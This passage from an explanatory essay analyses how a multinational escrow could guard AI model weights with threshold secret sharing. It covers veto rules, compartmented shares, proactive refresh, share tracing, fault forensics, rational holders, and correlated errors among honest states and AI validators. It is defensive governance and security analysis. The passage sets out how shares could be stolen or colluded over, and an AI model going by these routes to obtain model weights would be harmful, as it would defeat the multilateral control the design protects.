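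Software that counts weighted votes can also fail outright. In August 2024 the Ronin bridge, which by then required approval from at least 70 per cent of its operators, lost about $12 million after an upgrade. Three Sigma's *Introduction to Ronin Network Bridge* explains that the upgrade did not set the operators' weights properly and left the minimum vote at zero, so any signature was enough. Well-meaning hackers exploited the error and returned the money. A limit on each withdrawal kept the loss down, and Ronin paused the bridge about 40 minutes after the first suspicious transaction, according to The Block's *Ronin bridge pauses amid $11.8 million outflow to MEV bot white hats* (2024).

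A software error can reduce a threshold to zero if a program enforces it by checking the votes behind a release order, but not if the threshold is built into Shamir's polynomial. This is a reason to keep the key threshold reasonably high even if a separate quorum has to approve each opening.

### Why powerful states want a veto

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that either an AI chip's owner or a quorum of states could set the rules that the chip's built-in processor enforces. The third part of the study, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie), compares the basic design, in which each approver has a veto, with one in which a change needs *k* of *n* votes.

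They expect major states to insist on vetoes. Under *k*-of-*n* voting, a large enough coalition could pass rules that slow a type of chip or model used mainly by one state, perhaps to punish it or to make it share its technology. No technical mechanism can clearly guarantee that rules will be neutral. A state that might be targeted would therefore try to negotiate enough votes to block changes by itself, which amounts to a veto.

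Vetoes also have drawbacks. New restrictions go ahead only if the approver least worried about the risk agrees to them, and adding approvers makes deadlock and delay more likely. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one approver's seat. They also acknowledge an argument for letting a supermajority overrule a single state, which could keep that state from becoming too powerful. States might accept this arrangement if none of them knew which one it would be used against.

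Aarne and Petrie put the number of votes needed to block a change at *n* − *k*, which is one too few. If a state has *n* − *k* votes, the others have exactly *k* and can pass the change. Blocking a *k*-of-*n* decision takes

n − k + 1

votes. With nine states and a threshold of six, that is four votes, not three. With 100 votes and a threshold of 67, a veto takes 34 votes. The error does not affect their argument, but it would matter to a state that negotiated for exactly *n* − *k* votes and believed that it had a veto.

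They also mention that a state with several votes could divide them among independent representatives, but they expect governments to make their representatives vote together. For fault tolerance, all the votes that one government controls belong in the same fail-prone set, whoever casts them.

Their case for vetoes is weaker for a weight escrow than for chip rules, where an outvoted state may lose the use of its own hardware. A state outvoted on opening the escrow loses control over a model that the project owns jointly. That loss may still be serious, but a veto would also let the state deny the model to everyone else, and MacAskill's escrow exists partly to take that power away from the United States.

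### Requiring consent from each side

States that want mutual vetoes can build them into the way the key is shared. Simmons (1990), in *How to (Really) Share a Secret*, considered a treaty under which an action needs the consent of two members of a Russian control team and two members of an American one. An ordinary four-member threshold would not guarantee this, because four members of the same team could meet it. In what Simmons calls a compartmented scheme, no number of people from one country can make up for a missing approval from the other.

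One simple way to do this is to split the secret in two before sharing it. With the prime 7 and the secret 1 from the earlier example, the American half could be 5 and the Russian half 3, because their sum, 8, leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7. A dealer chooses the first half at random, so neither half alone gives any information about the secret. The dealer then splits each half among that country's team with a threshold of two.

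Simmons's *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* extends the treaty case to any number of parties, none of whom can substitute for another. Each party can decide how many of its officials must agree before it consents. A state in a weight escrow could do the same with its key share, so that one disloyal official could not hand it over.

For the nine founders, a compartmented rule might require three of the five bloc members and two of the other four. A veto for the United States alone would split the key into one half for Washington and another for the remaining eight, any five of whom could rebuild their half. These rules compare as follows with the ones above:

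| Rule for opening the weights | States outside the bloc that the bloc must win over | Can the rest open the weights if any two states withhold their shares? | Can they do so if the whole bloc withholds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any six of nine | 1 | Yes | No |
| All four outside the bloc, or any seven | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Thirteen shares, two for each state outside the bloc, threshold eight | 2 | Yes | Yes |
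| Three of the bloc and two of the other four | 2 | Yes | No |
| The United States and any five others | 1 | Only if the United States is not one of the two | No |

The compartmented rule protects better against the bloc than a six-of-nine threshold does and takes only five states to satisfy, but it lets either side keep the weights closed. In a treaty to control nuclear weapons, both sides may want exactly that, since inaction is usually the safe outcome. Designers of an escrow that must also guarantee access have to weigh this protection against the harm of a long refusal.

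Simmons objected to giving important members extra shares, as the 13-share rule does, because those members would have to guard more secret information. He had in mind people who might need to memorise it. For governments this is a minor burden, since even 52 shares of a 256-bit key take up less than two kilobytes. The greater danger is that one theft from a state with many shares can bring the thief close to the threshold.

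His second paper also describes shares that are useless until someone activates them. In its main example, a missile battery has twelve officers, any two of whom should be able to launch once a superior commander delegates the authority. The officers receive their shares in peacetime, but even all twelve shares together reveal nothing about the launch code until the commander sends one more piece of information. An escrow could give that last piece to a treaty body, which would release it only after a valid vote. This would protect the key even if every state's share leaked, but the treaty body would gain a veto, and the states could lose the key if the body lost its piece.

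### Members that choose whom to trust

The rules so far apply to the whole group. In a federated system, such as the payment network Stellar, each member instead decides for itself whose agreement it needs before it acts. *The Sum of Its Parts* (Florian, Henningsen and colleagues, 2020) analyses how safe such systems are. Each member names one or more sets of members, each including itself, and accepts a decision once everyone in one of those sets agrees. A quorum is then a group that contains at least one such set for each of its members.

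These individual choices can make one member far more important than anyone planned. In a five-member example from Florian and colleagues, members 0, 1 and 2 form one quorum, and members 0, 3 and 4 form another. Because member 0 is in both, it can block every decision alone, and if it is dishonest, it can also get contradictory decisions approved. The United States would have the same power if it could approve an order either with the United Kingdom and Canada or with Japan and South Korea.

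Florian and colleagues measure this risk by finding the smallest groups that can block every decision and the smallest that can split the system. If all nine states use a threshold of six, blocking takes four members and splitting takes three, as before. When members choose different thresholds, the smallest groups may be much smaller, as in the example.

Any state can join a federated escrow without the founders' permission, but Florian and colleagues found that joining such a system does not bring influence. Often only a small "top tier" of members determines whether the system can stall or split. They proved that, unless members are willing to risk contradictory decisions, this tier can change only with the cooperation of those already in it. If China joined the nine founders on these terms, it could follow their decisions but could not affect them until founders chose to rely on its agreement.

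The key cannot be federated in this way, because the dealer fixes the threshold for everyone. But each state can decide when to hand over its own share, and promises between governments can let fewer states block access than the official threshold implies. Suppose any six of nine shares open the weights, so access should still be possible if three states refuse. Also suppose that Japan has promised to release its share only if South Korea does, and that the Netherlands has made the same promise to Germany. If South Korea and Germany refuse, four shares are missing and the other five states cannot open the weights.

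Checking a large federated system for such weaknesses can take an impractical amount of computing, since the time needed may grow exponentially with the number of members. Nine states form only 512 possible groups, which a computer can check immediately. The founders would first have to tell each other about any such promises, including secret ones.

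## What it takes to assume a limit on dishonest states

Every bound so far takes *d*, the number of dishonest states, as given. An engineer setting a similar limit for a data centre can look up how often such machines have failed. Nobody has a comparable record for governments that guard key shares, and a treaty's limit has to hold for as long as the weights are worth stealing. Setting the limit at two for nine founders is therefore a forecast about thefts that the victims may not notice, deals that leave no record, temptations that grow with the model's value, and mistakes that honest governments make together.

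### Shares stolen one at a time

A limit that is safe to assume for one year may be unrealistic for twenty. Suppose that each year a thief has a 5 per cent chance of copying any given state's key share, independently of the others. In any one year, the chance that the thief gets three or more of the nine shares is below 1 per cent. But a stolen share works for as long as the other holders keep theirs unchanged. If they do so for 20 years, the thief's chance of getting any particular share is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent, and the chance of getting at least six is 59 per cent.

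*How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) introduced this kind of adversary, which moves through a network, controlling only a fraction of the machines at any moment, but may eventually reach all of them. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) applied the idea to Shamir's scheme. The holders replace all their shares at regular intervals without changing the key, so a thief has to collect enough shares within a single interval. If the key must stay secret for five years, weekly replacement cuts the thief's available time from five years to one week.

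The holders take a second polynomial that is zero at *x* = 0 and add its value at each share's position to that share. This changes the shares but not the secret. In the earlier example with the prime 7 and the secret 1, the five shares were 2, 2, 1, 6 and 3. Adding the polynomial x² + x, whose values leave remainders 2, 6, 5, 6 and 2, gives the new shares 4, 1, 6, 5 and 5. Any three of these still give the secret. Suppose a thief has the old shares of persons 1 and 3 and the new share of person 5. The multipliers for that group are 1, 4 and 3, so the thief computes 2·1 + 1·4 + 5·3 = 21, which leaves remainder 0 instead of 1. The thief cannot correct the result without knowing the added polynomial.

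The states can refresh their shares without a dealer. Each one draws its own random polynomial, sends every other state its value on that polynomial, and adds the values it receives to its old share. *Pivot* (2026), a scheme that uses this method, notes that one honest contribution is enough to make the new polynomial unpredictable.

A dishonest state could, however, use a refresh to destroy the key. If its polynomial is not zero at *x* = 0, the new shares belong to a different key, and the honest states may erase their old shares before they notice. Herzberg and colleagues therefore build on Feldman's method for checking shares. For a six-of-nine key, a state that draws the polynomial c₁x + c₂x² + … + c₅x⁵ publishes a fixed number *g* raised to the power of each coefficient. When state *j* receives its value *u*, it checks that

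g^u = (g^c₁)^j · (g^c₂)^(j²) · … · (g^c₅)^(j⁵).

The arithmetic is modulo a large prime, and nobody can feasibly compute the coefficients from the published numbers. The right-hand side has no constant term, so values that pass the check cannot change the key.

If the states refresh their shares every year and remove any intruder at the same time, the thief has to steal six shares in the same year. The chance of that is about 1 in 870,000 each year, or 2 in 100,000 over 20 years. The result depends heavily on the key threshold:

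| Key threshold | Chance of a leak in 20 years without refreshing | With yearly refresh and recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99% | 15% |
| 4 | 94% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 81% | 0.07% |
| 6 | 59% | 0.002% |

The table gives a strong reason to set the key threshold above three, the minimum when two states are dishonest.

Removing intruders matters as much as replacing shares. Herzberg and colleagues assume that operators can remove an intruder once they detect it, for example by rebooting the server. A spy who stays in place can read each new share as it arrives, and if every spy stays, the chance of a leak returns to 59 per cent. Rebooting does nothing about a dishonest government. If two of the nine states are dishonest throughout and cooperate with the thief, the thief needs only four of the other seven shares. In that case, yearly refreshes reduce the chance of a leak over 20 years from 79 per cent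 to about 0.4 per cent. Refreshing can keep thefts from adding to the number of dishonest states, but it gives no reason to believe that the number started at two.

The calculation's weakest assumption is independence. Suppose all nine states use the same device, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a flaw in it exposes every share. The chance of a leak over 20 years is then 2 per cent, more than 800 times the table's figure for a six-of-nine key.

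A six-of-nine key also falls outside Herzberg and colleagues' guarantee, which requires the intruder to control fewer than half of the holders at a time, so at most four of nine, with a threshold of five. The refresh arithmetic works for any threshold, but Herzberg and colleagues also want the honest holders to be able to rebuild the key after the intruder has destroyed every share under its control. If five of nine states are compromised, the other four cannot rebuild a six-of-nine key. *Communication-Efficient Proactive Secret Sharing for Dynamic Groups with Dishonest Majorities* (Eldefrawy, Lepoint and Leroux, 2019) gives a scheme that can keep a secret hidden from a corrupt majority.

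For refreshing the shares, Herzberg and colleagues assume a common clock and a broadcast channel that reaches every holder instantly, which governments in a crisis may not have. Since conflicting replacements of the shares can destroy the key, each refresh should require a quorum's approval. In *Pivot*, the holders erase their old shares only after the new ones have taken effect. A state that was out of contact will return with an obsolete share, and the others must help it compute a current one, which they can do without learning that share. They temporarily add a random polynomial that is zero at the returning state's position and send that state their altered shares, from which it can compute its own share but not the key.

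### When a state leaves or joins

A state that leaves the escrow may promise to erase its key share, but nobody can check that it has destroyed every copy. If the remaining states do nothing, the share keeps working, and the former member could open the weights with any five current members. Once they refresh their shares, the former member's share works only with five others from the old set. If two of the remaining eight states are dishonest and kept their old shares, they and the former member have three old shares between them. They would need three more from honest states that forgot to erase a backup.

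The key stays the same through every refresh, so six old shares would open any copy of the encrypted file, including one that the former member took home. Encrypting the file again under a new key would protect only later versions of the model that the former member never received. Similarly, raising the threshold from five to six gives no protection against five states that all kept their shares from before the change.

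Handing the key to a new group creates an additional risk. *CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) presents a procedure for groups whose membership keeps changing. The new group may overlap with the old one and may have a different size and threshold. Both groups are active during the handover, so an attacker who can corrupt *t* members of each may control 2*t* in total. Hacking Distributed's *Decentralize Your Secrets with CHURP* (2019) gives an example in which any three of five shares rebuild the key. An attacker who corrupts two members of each group can obtain three different shares, enough to rebuild the key. CHURP prevents this by temporarily raising the number of shares needed from three to five.

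If each of two nine-member groups has two dishonest states, those states can together collect at most four different shares during a handover. A key threshold of five or six is high enough to withstand this even without a temporary increase, but a threshold of three or four is not.

### Proof against states that sign twice

A limit on dishonest states is easier to believe if cheating leaves evidence that others can use to punish it. In *BFT Protocol Forensics*, Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied what honest members can prove after too many dishonest ones have caused a contradiction. In a version of PBFT with 3*f* + 1 members who sign every message, the honest members can always prove the guilt of at least *f* + 1 culprits if no more than 2*f* members are dishonest. With seven states, they can prove the guilt of at least three if no more than four are dishonest. They need only the contradictory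 orders and one honest member's records.

In the simplest case, the two orders are the proof, because every state whose signature appears on both is guilty. Any two quorums of five out of seven, or of six out of nine, share at least three states.

Dishonest states can make the contradiction harder to trace by spreading it over time. Suppose a quorum has approved running the model in Canada, and then the primary, which proposes orders, fails. When the states report to the new primary, dishonest ones that signed for Canada can omit that approval from their signed reports, which may free honest states to approve running the model in Japan. Honest states can prove guilt only by comparing a dishonest state's report with its earlier signature.

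Some versions of PBFT leave no such proof. One replaces many of the signatures with authentication codes, which the sender and recipient compute from a secret key they share. A code convinces the recipient but not a third party, because the recipient could have produced it too. This version is just as safe when at most *f* members are faulty, but Sheng and colleagues proved that after a contradiction it may be impossible to establish anyone's guilt. They also assume signatures that list the signers, because threshold signatures can hide who signed.

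Relying on prompt messages lets nine states tolerate four dishonest ones, but it also makes culprits harder to identify if there are more than four. Sheng and colleagues proved that when more than *f* members of a group of 2*f* + 1 are dishonest, the honest ones may be able to identify at most one culprit, even if they pool all their records. Five dishonest states could therefore cause contradictory orders, and there could be no proof against four of them.

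### Conspiracies that leave no signatures

Six states can meet in secret, pool their key shares to rebuild the key, and decrypt their own copy of the file without signing anything. If the weights later turn up where they should not be, any of 84 groups of six could be responsible, and an innocent state may have no way to prove that it was not involved.

*Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) proposes a way to identify holders that sell their shares. In its example, a buyer offers $100 for each share and supplies software that disguises the shares, then recovers the secret from enough of them. Under Shamir's scheme, even a dealer who traced a share to its seller could not prove the sale in court, because the dealer knew every share from the start and could have fabricated the evidence.

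One scheme for tracing holders who sell their shares gives each share two parts. Only the holder knows the first part, which stops the dealer from framing an honest holder. The second part hides a secret that only the dealer knows, which helps the dealer trace a dishonest holder. The dealer runs the buyer's software on altered versions of the submitted material and uses the results to identify a seller, with evidence that a judge can check.

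Investigators need that material as well as the software, and might get both if the buyer were an undercover agent or the police seized the buyer's records. Goyal and colleagues left open the case in which the sellers use multi-party computation to recover the secret together. They also acknowledge that tracing becomes meaningless once enough holders conspire directly to rebuild the secret, and describe such systems as a deterrent rather than complete protection. Goyal, Jain and Partap (2025), in *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited*, later showed that recovery software can easily defeat the tracing guarantees of all the earlier schemes, and proposed new schemes that meet a stronger definition. Tracing might therefore discourage a state from selling its share to an outsider, but it would not catch six states that met privately to combine their shares.

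*Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, by Gong, Kate and colleagues, aims to deter holders from pooling their shares by rewarding those who betray the others. In its simplest mechanism, the first holder to prove that it knows the secret receives a reward and all the others pay a penalty. For a six-of-nine key, this works if at most four holders would conspire regardless of the penalty. Any six conspirators then include at least two that care about the penalty. Only one of them can report first, so a holder that expects another to do so has a reason not to join.

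If five holders would conspire no matter the consequences, a sixth can join them, report first and collect the reward. The three innocent states then incur the penalty along with the guilty ones. The mechanism cannot exempt them, because any six holders could have rebuilt the key.

Gong and colleagues avoid punishing innocent holders by restricting which groups can open the secret. In one of their examples, which has seven members, only seven of the 35 possible groups of three can rebuild it. Any two members belong to exactly one of the seven groups, so if a single group conspires and two of its members report, the third can be identified. The restriction reduces availability, since three absent members may be enough to block an opening, whereas blocking an ordinary three-of-seven threshold takes five. Any mechanism of this kind also needs someone who can make a government pay, perhaps by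 taking a large deposit in advance.

### When honesty depends on the prize

A government's honesty may depend on what it stands to gain. A state that would not risk its alliances to steal an ordinary AI model for office work might risk them to steal a model it expected to provide a large military advantage. The other founders would be tempted at the same time, so the number of dishonest states could rise from zero to five when the escrow matters most.

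The BAR model, which Aiyer and colleagues introduced in 2005 for services run jointly by separate organisations, includes altruistic and rational members as well as Byzantine ones. Altruistic members follow the rules even when it is against their interests, and rational members follow them only when it serves their interests. Designers still have to assume a limit on the number of Byzantine members, but any number of the others may be rational if the rules make cooperation their best choice. For an escrow, the designers would have to know what each rational government wants, and the treaty would have to make cheating worse for it than complying.

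Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, consider holders that are all rational. Each wants first to learn the secret, and second for as few others as possible to learn it. The paper shows that under Shamir's scheme, such holders would never send their shares.

Suppose all the holders must broadcast at the same moment and the threshold is six. If at least five others send their shares, a holder can rebuild the secret whether or not it sends its own, and by staying silent it may prevent the others from rebuilding it. If fewer than five others send theirs, sending its own won't help it learn the secret. Staying silent is therefore never worse for the holder than sending, and is sometimes better.

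Spreading the exchange over several rounds does not help if everyone knows which round is last. Nobody has a reason to send a share in that round, so nobody has a reason to send one in the round before, and so on back to the first.

Halpern and Teague make the end of the exchange unpredictable. In a simple version for three holders who need all three shares, each tosses a coin and sends its share only if the coin lands heads. They then reveal their coins. If someone with heads has stayed silent, the others stop for good. If nobody has cheated but they have not all learned the secret, they receive new shares and try again. A holder that cheats has a one-in-four chance of receiving both of the other shares and learning the secret alone. Otherwise the exchange ends and nobody learns it.

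This version fails when exactly two coins land heads, because the holder with tails then receives both of the other shares and learns the secret alone without cheating. In the corrected version, the holders combine their coin tosses so that they send shares only when exactly one coin or all three land heads. Each holder can tell whether to send without seeing the others' coins.

The more a holder gains from learning the secret alone, the slower the exchange becomes. Suppose that learning the secret with the others is worth 1 to a holder, learning it alone is worth 10, and not learning it is worth 0. In the corrected version, a holder whose turn it is to send will be tempted to stay silent unless the coins land heads less than a quarter of the time. At that rate, the three holders need more than 64 attempts on average before all their coins land heads together. The procedure also requires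 that whoever issues new shares is honest and that messages arrive promptly. Halpern and Teague believe that no such procedure can work if message delays have no limit.

Their assumptions suit some states better than others. *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) illustrates them with heirs who each hold a share of the location of a pot of gold, and who gain more if fewer of the others find it. A state that wants a military advantage is in a similar position, but one that wants the model for its hospitals may not mind if its partners have it too, so it gains little by staying silent. The escrow could also reduce the temptation to stay silent by having the states send their shares to a sealed device that gives either all of them access or none.

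Both approaches replace a count of dishonest states with assumptions about what governments want. These assumptions may be easier to discuss openly than a list of suspects, but they are still forecasts. If the designers underestimate how much the weights will be worth in ten years, they may misjudge all nine governments at once.

### Honest states that are wrong together

Nine honest governments could still wrongly open the weights if they all believed the same false report. *The Honest Quorum Problem* examines a similar failure among AI validators, systems that vote on proposed changes to computer infrastructure. The validators follow the voting rules, reply on time and never sign contradictory votes, but a change that violates a security policy can still pass if enough of them misjudge it. Although the paper is about AI validators, its counting argument applies to any group that approves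 orders by voting, including a group of states.

The paper adds two numbers to the limit on dishonest members. Let *e* be the largest number of honest members that might approve the same invalid order. Let *u* be the largest number of honest members whose approval might be missing when an order is valid, for example because they misjudge it, abstain or reply too late. The threshold *m* then has to satisfy three conditions:

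- *m* > *d* + *e*, so that the dishonest and mistaken members cannot approve an invalid order by themselves.
- 2*m* − *n* > *d*, so that two contradictory orders cannot both be valid on paper.
- *m* ≤ *n* − *d* − *u*, so that enough members remain to approve a valid order.

The second condition is the usual overlap rule. It omits *e* because an honest member that makes a mistake still signs only one of two contradictory orders.

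For nine states with two dishonest, the second condition requires a threshold of at least six. At six, an invalid order fails even if three honest states mistakenly sign it along with the two dishonest ones, but it passes if a fourth honest state makes the same mistake. A valid order can still pass if one honest state and both dishonest states refuse to sign. A threshold of seven would withstand four mistaken honest states, but one honest state could block a valid order if the two dishonest ones also refused to sign.

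Treating mistaken members as dishonest would require a much larger group. With two dishonest states and three mistaken ones, the classical bound requires 3 × 5 + 1 = 16 members, while nine are enough under the conditions that treat the two kinds separately.

Finding a believable value for *e* is difficult. The paper proposes testing a group of AI validators on tasks with known answers and choosing a limit that their shared errors will exceed only with a small, stated probability. It recommends repeating the test about every 30 days and whenever one of the models changes. The conditions also apply to states, but this method of estimating the numbers does not, because governments would face few decisions about opening the weights, might disagree for years about which were correct, and could change their judgement after an election.

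Adding states helps only if they do not all make the same mistakes. If each of nine states independently misjudged an order one time in ten, the chance that at least six would do so is about 6 in 100,000. If all nine relied on one intelligence report that was wrong one time in ten, the chance would be 10 per cent, and adding states that relied on the same report would not reduce it. *The Honest Quorum Problem* proves that a shared cause of error sets a minimum risk. It also cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program failed together.

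Dishonest states can make shared mistakes more likely. According to the paper, an average error rate may be misleading if an adversary chooses which cases the members judge. Two states that wanted a wrongful opening could wait for a crisis in which the evidence was unusually confusing, or plant a false report.

The paper also proves that no rule that only counts votes can guarantee that the approved orders are valid. The members need another basis for trust, such as a trusted verifier, independent evidence or a well-supported limit on how many of them will make the same mistake. If release orders must include an inspectors' report, the inspectors should collect their own evidence. Before voting, each state could also record which sources it used. If six approvals all rested on one source, the states would know to check it before they released the key.
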